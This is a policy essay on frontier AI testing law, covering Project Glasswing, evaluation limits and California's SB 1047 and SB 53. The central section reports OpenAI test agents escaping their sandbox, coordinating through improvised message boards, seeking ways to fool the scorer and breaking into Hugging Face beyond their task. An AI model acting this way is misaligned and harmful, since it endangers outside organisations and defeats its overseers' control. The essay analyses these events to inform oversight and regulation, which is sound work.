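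Anderljung and colleagues accept much of the premise. They write that the harm from a model's action may depend almost entirely on context that is not visible during development. But they conclude that rules that apply only to particular uses, such as medicine or policing, will miss criminals, because the developer cannot foresee who will use a general-purpose model or for what.

The disagreement is partly about which harms to consider. For phishing, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right, since almost any language model can write a convincing email and the useful defences are outside the model. Their argument is weaker for abilities with few harmless uses or few outside defences. A model that can take over a poorly defended network without help is dangerous only if someone uses it to do so, but someone probably will once anyone can download it. Testing can also support the defences they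 prefer. If a test shows that a model can exploit a certain kind of flaw, software companies can start looking for that flaw.

### Small developers and incumbents

Testing has a large fixed cost, which is harder for small companies to pay. A $50 million bill would be 1% of annual revenue for a company that earned $5 billion and 50% for one that earned $100 million. A university group that had spent $5 million on an open-weight model could not pay it.

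The usual reply is to exempt everyone except the few companies that build frontier models. Anderljung and colleagues suggest starting with models trained with more than some very large amount of computing power, which would have exempted every university in 2023. This solves most of the cost problem, but better methods let developers do more with less computing power, so a fixed threshold will eventually miss dangerous models. People can also change a released model cheaply. In 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA in an attempt to imitate ChatGPT. A law could hardly require every such project to repeat the original developer's tests, so those tests would have to account for what others might do with the model.

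Even among developers above the threshold, those releasing open-weight models would bear a heavier burden. They cannot count on filters or account monitoring after release, so if a test result is worrying, they may have to choose between publishing a dangerous model and not publishing at all. UK AISI notes that organisations can run open-weight models without sending data to the developer, adapt them freely, and rely on them not to change. The public would lose these benefits if a model were not published.

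Critics also suspect, reasonably, that established companies support regulation because it keeps out competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for federal rules, and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*. But a company can benefit from a law that is also good for the public, so its motives do not show whether the law is a good one. It is more useful to look at who would run the tests and who could stop a release. Letting large companies write the standards would give them an obvious way to exclude rivals. A published test that any developer could take, with the government paying for smaller developers, would make that much harder.

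### What about foreign models?

An American law cannot make a Chinese company test its models before publishing them. If foreign open-weight models are only a few months behind, the law may slow American companies without keeping dangerous abilities from criminals.

For example, Zhipu AI, known outside China as Z.ai, released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In a test of writing exploits for flaws in Google Chrome, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari. That difference could easily be due to chance. On a set of 100 harder tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in only 4%, but its predecessor GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

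Other results show a larger gap. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found another Chinese model, Kimi K3, well behind the leading American models at hacking. These findings are compatible because the leading models keep improving. An open-weight model can match the capabilities that alarmed people in April and still be far behind the best closed model of the autumn.

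For the law, the size of the gap matters less than what attackers can still do despite it. If GLM-5.3 can break into most small companies, stronger closed models add little danger for those companies but could still endanger better-defended ones. Testing also has some value when it comes too late to affect a release. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, so defenders could at least learn what they were facing.

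The objection is therefore strongest against a law meant only to keep a dangerous ability from attackers permanently. It is weaker against a law meant to gain time, as Anthropic tried to do with Mythos Preview.

### What Project Glasswing bought

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to selected companies and to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic said at the launch that abilities like the model's would soon spread, possibly to people who were not committed to using them safely. The software developer Simon Willison, who had no part in the project, thought the restriction sounded necessary (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*).

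Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's initial partners, about 50 in all, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. The web security company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated as serious. They judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be both real and serious. But by late May the maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

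Anthropic expected many more fixes to follow. In June the security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures it would not explain. The figures for open-source software have since got worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes on 2 November. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since early September but only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it and rated six others as minor.

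These numbers probably make the project look less successful than it was. The 37,966 findings include minor flaws and ones that nobody has checked. The record also appears to cover only Anthropic's own scan of open-source projects, since Mozilla alone fixed more flaws in one version of Firefox than the record lists in total. VulnCheck counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice as many as the record shows as fixed. It notes that attackers are known to have used only two of them, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the project aimed to find flaws before attackers could use them, so the number would also be low if the project had succeeded.

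The head start was short. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3 two months later, and by the end of September Fasano and colleagues had written that such models had "now arrived". Large companies that could repair their own software had used the time well, but volunteers had received thousands of reports they could not handle.

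Restricting the model also kept it from many defenders. In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, in industries such as power, water and healthcare, but it thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need tools this powerful. Those outside the project had to use weaker models, which were still useful. Businesses used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks.

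Project Glasswing shows how a test can lead to useful action. Anthropic restricted the model because it had found out what the model could do. The project is weaker evidence for a testing law, because no law required Anthropic to do any of this, and a law that only required testing would not have required the head start. The benefit may not carry over to biology. A software company can fix a flaw in weeks, but developing and distributing a vaccine or improving ventilation in public buildings usually takes much longer.

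### Could other measures do the job?

Lawmakers could try to limit the damage from AI misuse without requiring tests before release. The table lists five ways of doing so.

| Measure | Does it help against open-weight models? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Only if a court can identify and reach the developer | The developer pays after the harm, if it can |
| Faster patching | Yes | Attackers can learn from the patches |
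| DNA-order screening | Yes | It covers only some biological attacks |
| Customer checks | No | Attackers can use stolen accounts |
| Monitoring after release | No | Someone may be harmed before the company notices |

**Liability** would leave companies free to decide how to be careful. Kierans and colleagues argue that American courts could already hold a developer negligent for ignoring sensible precautions, even if its competitors ignored them too. In a 1932 case, a court blamed the owner of a tugboat for not carrying a working radio, although most tugboats had none, because a radio cost much less than the lost cargo. A court could apply the same reasoning to a developer that skipped a $50 million test.

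However, the victim would first have to show which model the attackers had used and that it made a difference. The Binance theft shows how hard that can be. Nuclear operators are liable for harm caused by intruders if their security was inadequate, and Kierans and colleagues would like a similar rule for AI companies. Such a rule would give developers a stronger reason to test, and the test results would help a court decide whether a developer had been careless.

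**Faster patching** protects against every attacker, whichever model they use. Project Glasswing suggests that it needs money and people more than better ways of finding flaws. Patching also has to become much faster. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. Using about $1,000 of computing power, the model worked out what each fix was for and built an attack that could read the files of anyone who opened a web page. It did this for six recent versions of the browser. Software makers could reduce this danger by publishing a fix only when users can install it, though that is difficult for open-source projects, which do most of their work in public.

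In **DNA-order screening**, companies that sell synthetic DNA check whether an order matches a known dangerous sequence and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. Like patching, it works whichever model advised the attacker. It doesn't stop cyberattacks or someone who extracts a poison from a plant. If most of the benefit that forecasters expected from screening and model safeguards together comes from screening, the case for testing models for biological risks is considerably weaker.

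Customer checks let a company offer dangerous abilities to people with a legitimate use for them. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for example, gives approved security professionals access to its models without some of the usual safeguards. This is much more precise than refusing everyone, but the company can only know which abilities to restrict by testing the model.

Monitoring after release can reveal misuse that no tester thought of. Anthropic discovered the GTG-1002 campaign this way, but only after the hackers had broken into some of their targets. Finding misuse this late may be acceptable for ordinary crime, where the company can ban the users and improve its safeguards before most of the harm occurs, but it would be terrible if the model had helped someone cause an epidemic.

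## Can tests find the danger, and can they be run safely?

The case for testing before release depends on two assumptions, that tests can find the danger and that they can be run without causing harm. Both became harder to rely on in 2026. The best models grew too capable for many existing tests, and in July OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test.

### How a test can miss a danger

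Testers can underestimate a model by failing to bring out its full ability. In 2024 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-4o as an agent, reviewed about 150 of its failures, and estimated that more training or better tools could plausibly fix around half of them. METR then took ten failed attempts in which the agent had drawn a conclusion without evidence and removed that mistake by hand, after which four of the ten succeeded. An attacker could make similar improvements, so a low score may reflect the testers' effort more than the model's limits.

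OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that many earlier tests treated models like chatbots. Such tests can't show what an agent does with tools and several hours to work. Short access makes the problem worse, because testers who get a model a few days before release may have no time to build a good harness, and customers may build a better one months later.

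A test also stops being informative once models pass nearly all of it. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research, because it could not easily replace entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Opus 4.6 already scored near the maximum on most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this argument, partly because the survey was so small and its questions were too coarse. Testers of hacking ability have the same problem when a model solves every puzzle they have.

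Safeguard tests have a statistical limit as well. If testers make *n* independent attempts to get past a model's protections and all of them fail, then at 95% confidence:

highest plausible success rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If testers attempt 300 attacks and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, attackers who made 10,000 similar attempts might succeed about 100 times. They may also invent new methods after the testing ends.

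Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

### False alarms

A test can make a model look more dangerous than it is, for example if testers count cheating as success. When METR (2026) measured how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Counting all cheating as failure could make a model look less capable than it is, since it might have been able to do the task honestly.

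False alarms matter most when dangerous models are rare. Suppose that developers release 20 frontier models in a year and two are truly dangerous. A test flags 75% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the others:

correct warnings = 2 × 0.75 = 1.5

false alarms = 18 × 0.2 = 3.6

About 70% of the warnings would be false. If each false alarm delayed a release by 30 days and cost the developer $300 million, as in the earlier example, the industry would lose about $1.1 billion a year.

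Regulators could cut the expected number of false alarms to 0.7 by acting only when a second, independent test agreed with the first, but the expected number of dangerous models missed would rise from 0.5 to about 0.9. The better choice depends on the harm. For a model that might help cause an epidemic, several false alarms could be worth one correct warning. It also depends on the response, since restricting one ability to approved customers is much less disruptive than holding back the whole model.

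### What outside testers need

Outside testers need time, computing power and a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Government testers have had some of these. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI says it gave early versions of its o3 model to UK AISI and to the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The American testers examined the model's cyber and biological capabilities. In 2026 UK AISI tested the two Astra models with their cyber safeguards off.

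OpenAI gave METR good access to GPT-5.6 Sol. It provided the final model, a version with its restrictions removed, the model's unedited reasoning, and a guide to OpenAI's own harness. It also answered questions about its safety practices. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

Funding is another problem for evaluators. METR takes no payment for evaluations but accepts free use of companies' models, according to its *Featured Research*. It estimates that it used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credit in a single investigation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable way to support themselves, as reposted in Formosa Deportiva's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

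A government tester does not depend on the developer's money, and its staff can hold the security clearances needed to judge whether an answer about weapons reveals something secret. But it still depends on the developer's goodwill if the law gives it no right of access. Access to a model also does not let either kind of tester see how the developer supervises its own agents, and the failure at OpenAI was in that supervision.

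### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and was supposed to have no contact with the other agents. It could fetch software packages from a shared internal store called Artifactory, but it had no direct internet access. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability.

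The behaviour behind the attack had appeared two months earlier. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a training run on 8 May in which an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but left a file there. Four days later another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed some of this activity.

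Training had rewarded similar behaviour. OpenAI told one agent to give a social media post a particular time but provided no way to set it. The agent took control of its computer, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack and found that such probing had become more common as training went on.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. OpenAI then discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of it, fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

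The next day agents found another way to leave messages, using folder names. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that more than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

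Many of the agents had impossible tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents took only four hours to develop a way to cheat on any task, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). They could work out the text that served as proof of success. But they expected the automated scorer to check their records and reject an improperly obtained answer, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. METR understands that OpenAI's version had no such check.

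Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find clues about the scorer. On 10 July an agent found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Early the next day it found a way to make the company's servers reveal data, and hundreds of agents dropped their projects to join. About 700 took part in the attack. Within 13 hours of first running commands on Hugging Face's systems, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They also downloaded four private collections of code. The attack ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access.

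OpenAI did not know at first that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, while investigating another alarm.

About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. On either account, they were trying to do well on a test, and no person had asked them to attack Hugging Face. METR also found that agents recognised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, partly to help the other agents.

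METR's evidence is unusually detailed, since it includes about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. But there was far too much for people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. METR warns that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, may have given an overly charitable account of it. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the events in May and how training produced the behaviour, so the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of both.

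OpenAI says its commercial products are much safer than the agents in the test. It found that ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to break into other systems during ExploitGym, which is a reason not to expect the same behaviour from ordinary customers' agents. But OpenAI ran that experiment after the attack, when it already knew what behaviour to look for.

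### Other tests that went wrong

Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and entered outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Martin reported that Google's and Meta's models also reached real systems during tests that summer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. Most were presumably much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but they make it hard to blame the problem on one company's badly designed test.

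Moving tests outside the company does not remove the danger. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two external testing partners had seen its models act outside the limits of their tests. METR also notes that other companies' agents have built improvised message boards, citing UK AISI's report on unsanctioned behaviour in cyber testing. A law that required testing without also requiring secure conditions could therefore lead to more such incidents.

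OpenAI's main lesson was to use several independent barriers, so that one flaw is not enough for an agent to escape. It removed Artifactory from the test environment and restricted the routes to the internet. The number of agents still matters, though. Suppose that three independent barriers each stop 95% of escape attempts:

chance that one agent escapes = 0.05³ = 0.0125%

That is a one in 8,000 chance of escape per attempt. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 of them each tried once, we would expect two or three to get out, and they could show the others how. A test therefore needs both better barriers and people who will stop it when an alarm goes off.

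Strict isolation can make a test miss a real danger, because an agent that can't install ordinary software may fail a task that an attacker's agent would complete. Testers can partly avoid this by copying the software and websites an agent needs into a closed network. They can also remove impossible tasks. Doing so would have removed much of the reason for the July attack.

### California's lawsuit

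On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. He alleges that OpenAI's development and testing created a public nuisance and that the company misled the public about safety. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI company had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

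Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that OpenAI had told his office it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not all confirmed cyberattacks, but the complaint mentions other victims and alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

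OpenAI's report supports part of the state's case. By 5 July the company knew that agents in this test had taken over an internal system, yet it restarted such tests two days later. OpenAI concedes that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner. The claim that OpenAI knew what would happen is weaker, because the agents escaped in July through a flaw that nobody had found before. No court has ruled on the allegations.

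The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so 80 violations would mean only $200,000 per defendant. The more serious threat is Bonta's request that the court take any profits from the alleged misconduct and order OpenAI to change its practices, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. A court could then impose safety duties that no legislature had written for this situation, but only after the harm had occurred.

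### Evaluators inside the companies

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that testing a finished model from the outside reveals little about how a company uses it internally. They propose embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside the company with access to its systems, documents and staff. These evaluators could have asked in May why agents were leaving each other notes. Banks and nuclear plants already have on-site inspectors.

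METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026. One employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's agents and found several unknown weaknesses. METR's later investigation at OpenAI took six days over three visits, and its mistakes show how much time matters. Until the third visit, METR's staff thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a project, when it was actually the name of an agent, usually the one handing out assignments.

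In September Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, some evaluators have argued that anyone doing this work should have no other major commercial ties to the company they evaluate. Their concern is reasonable, since a firm that criticises a client may also lose its other business with that client.

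Anthropic's later agreement with METR is stronger. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers office space, company laptops and access similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block what METR publishes. It may ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data, but METR can tell readers whether it thinks the removal was justified.

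OpenAI has moved more slowly. In October it dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, embedded evaluators will learn much less if employees are afraid to talk to them. Also in October, according to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee reported finding new weaknesses after testing OpenAI's monitoring of its agents for three weeks.

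On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models might secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way.

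In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. The terms support his criticism, because each group gets only what OpenAI considers necessary for an agreed study. Even so, four months is much better than six days.

An evaluator's warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. Charnock and colleagues want a senior employee to be responsible for responding, with serious problems going to the board and, if necessary, the government. Many companies would have to create that role. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks, the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero.

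### When should testing happen?

The Hugging Face attack involved no criminal and no release, although the usual argument for testing before release is about misuse by criminals. A rule that applied only before release would not have covered the main model, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. The attack also happened during the kind of test such a rule would require.

The argument about misuse still stands, because the attack is good evidence that current models can break into a real company, and OpenAI expects criminals to use groups of agents in the same way. But the attack also shows that a law meant to prevent unauthorised action has to apply earlier. The table compares four points at which a law could require an assessment.

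| When | What it could catch | Main gap | Would it have applied to the Hugging Face attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training | Dangerous habits as they develop | The model and its tools are unfinished | Yes, from the first signs in May |
| Before internal use | Risks to the company's own systems and to outsiders its agents can reach | Tests may not count as "use" | Only if tests counted |
| Before release | Customers' misuse and weak safeguards | Models that stay inside the company | Not to the main model |
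| At regular intervals | Ignored warnings and gradual changes | Events between reviews | Only if a review came in time |

Testing during training has the best chance of catching a problem early, but testers can't fully assess every version of a model. If each full assessment cost $50 million, testing one version a week for 12 weeks would cost $600 million. Automated checks of agents' behaviour would be much cheaper. OpenAI found the rise in probing by searching old training records, so it could presumably have found some of it at the time. Such checks would reveal less about misuse, because the developer may not yet have built the safeguards that customers will face.

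Whether a rule about internal use would have covered the July attack depends on how the law defines "use". OpenAI was testing the research model, and only a few of its staff used it for research. If a law treated testing as a stage before use, a company could give thousands of agents hacking tasks without first showing that it could contain them. The law would have to require secure conditions before the first dangerous test, when nobody yet knows exactly what the model can do.

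The best time to test for misuse by customers is still just before release, because that is when testers can first try the finished safeguards. Release also gives the law a clear deadline, since companies know when they are selling a product, whereas training and internal use can overlap for months.

Regular reviews avoid the need to define these stages. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed companies over a period, whether or not they had released a model. But a regular review may not come in time. The first sign of trouble at OpenAI came 64 days before the break-in at Hugging Face, so a review every 91 days would have had about a 70% chance of falling between the two. The alarm on 27 June came only 14 days before the break-in, which gives a chance of about 15%. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators work in the company continuously and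 publish at least every quarter. An evaluator there on 27 June could have objected when staff let the test continue, though somebody at OpenAI would still have had to agree to stop it.

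## What do the laws in force require before release?

American state laws on frontier models mostly require large companies to publish a safety policy and follow it. None of them makes a developer pass a safety test before release. The European Union's AI Act does require testing, but the developer still decides whether to release the model. California nearly enacted a stricter law in 2024, and the state laws that followed are largely milder versions of it.

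### The law California nearly had

Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), lists four kinds of "critical harm" that a model might cause or materially enable:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
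- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from acts that would be serious crimes if a person committed them, by a model with limited human oversight
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The cyber definition covered both models that carried out an attack themselves and models that gave a person "precise instructions" for one. It also combined the damage from a series of attacks, so a criminal who did $5 million of damage to each of 100 power companies could have reached the threshold.

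Before training began, the developer had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or enabling a critical harm. The developer had to record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and it had to take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

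This required testing but not pre-approval, because no official had to agree to the release. The developer had to send the state attorney general a signed statement of compliance within 30 days after release. From 2026, the developer would also have needed a yearly independent audit.

An early draft of the bill set a harder test. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the draft defined a "positive safety determination" as a finding that the developer could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, with a margin for error. Existing tests are poor at showing that a danger is absent, so careful developers might never have been able to make that finding for a strong model. The final bill's standard of reasonable care was easier to meet but vaguer.

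If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximums would have been $100 million and then $300 million. The attorney general could also ask a court for an order against the developer, which might have stopped a release.

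### The arguments and the veto

Supporters of the bill wanted binding duties in place before a catastrophe, while opponents thought the evidence too thin to justify them. They also disagreed about who should be responsible when someone other than the developer misuses a model. The bill made developers take reasonable care over "derivatives", which included copies that other people had modified cheaply. A company that published an open-weight model would therefore have had to consider beforehand what strangers might do with it. This duty makes sense if the aim is to prevent misuse, since safeguards are often easy to remove, but it could also have discouraged companies from publishing such models.

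SB 1047's shutdown duty was also controversial. In its final form, it applied only to copies the developer controlled, so developers would not have had to shut down open-weight models on other people's computers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan all omit this duty. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time.

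Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and rested on too little evidence about how AI systems were developing.

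His point about small models was good, particularly for biology, where many potentially dangerous tools are small and cheap to run. But that is a reason to cover more models, and the law he signed a year later covers fewer developers. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies most of its duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The objection about high-risk settings is weaker when the concern is misuse, because criminals don't tell regulators what they are using a model for. Zvi Mowshowitz defends the bill on similar grounds in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, arguing that restrictions on use are unenforceable if developers have already built the system unsafely.

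Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he thought a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. Wiener replied that the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", as Legal Dive reports.

### What California requires now

Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, Senate Bill 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a short report about it. Developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, which the law calls large frontier developers, must do much more.

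A large developer has to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it responds, and how it uses outside testers. When the company releases a model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outsiders were involved in them.

The law therefore requires a company to do the tests it promises in its own framework, but does not specify which tests the framework must include. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger rules, points out that a company could say it does essentially nothing because it considers the risks unimportant. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The group adds that SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance and does not require a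 company to reduce a catastrophic risk that it finds. However, a company that had promised in its framework to reduce the risk would break the law by not doing so.

The law is also lenient about timing. The report can come out "before, or concurrently with" the model, so outsiders may have no chance to object before people start using it. But the law defines "release" more broadly than a public launch. It covers giving the model to any third party to use, unless the main purpose is developing or evaluating the model. Anthropic's sharing of Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing would probably count as a release.

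The framework required by SB 53 must also cover risks from a company's internal use of its models. About every three months, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks. The public does not see these summaries.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The month's delay in the earlier example would cost the developer $300 million in sales, 300 times the largest fine for one violation. A company might still obey to protect its reputation or to avoid many separate violations. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that fails to publish its short report faces no fine under it.

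### Does California's law cover hacking by people?

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
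- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's weapons clause clearly covers misuse because it describes a model helping somebody, but its cyber clause does not mention help. If a criminal gets an exploit from a model and uses it to shut down a power grid, the model has only assisted the attack. SB 1047 would have covered this case if the model's instructions were precise enough, but SB 53 appears not to, regardless of the number of deaths.

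This is odd, because the law's introductory findings mention "malicious uses" and list AI-enabled hacking among the dangers, yet the definition that creates the duties covers only part of that danger. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for employees of AI companies, likewise summarises the clause as covering "autonomous cyberattacks".

The clause does not exclude criminals altogether. It depends on whether anyone supervises the attack, so it could apply when a person gives an agent a target and leaves it to work alone. The law does not define "meaningful", which makes the cases in between hard to classify:

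| Attack | Would the model's conduct fit the cyber clause? |
|---|---|
| A hacker uses code that a chatbot wrote | No |
| The GTG-1002 campaign, in which people chose targets and approved the main steps | Probably not |
| An ARTEX user supplies a list of targets and leaves | Arguably |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Probably, since nobody directed the attack |

None of these attacks is known to have done enough damage to count as a catastrophe. The October 2026 theft from Binance did cost more than $1 billion, and the law's definition of property includes intangible property, which probably covers cryptocurrency. But people seem to have directed that attack, so the clause probably wouldn't cover it even if the AI tool they used had been essential.

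As a result, the law covers misuse well in biology but only partly in hacking, even though the evidence of danger is stronger and less disputed for hacking. A company could comply without testing how much its model helps a human hacker. In practice, the large developers do test for this and say so in their published policies. It is less clear whether California could punish a company for breaking that part of its policy, because the law defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing *catastrophic* risks. The gap should shrink as attackers hand more of the work to AI agents, but a lawmaker who wanted to close it now could borrow SB 1047's wording about precise instructions.

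The definition also counts harm only if it arises from a "single incident", so thousands of separate break-ins with the same model might never count as a catastrophe. It excludes information that the public could already get in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). This is a version of the marginal-risk test with a fixed baseline, so a developer can argue that its model only repeats what is in textbooks, but not that a rival's model would give the same answer.

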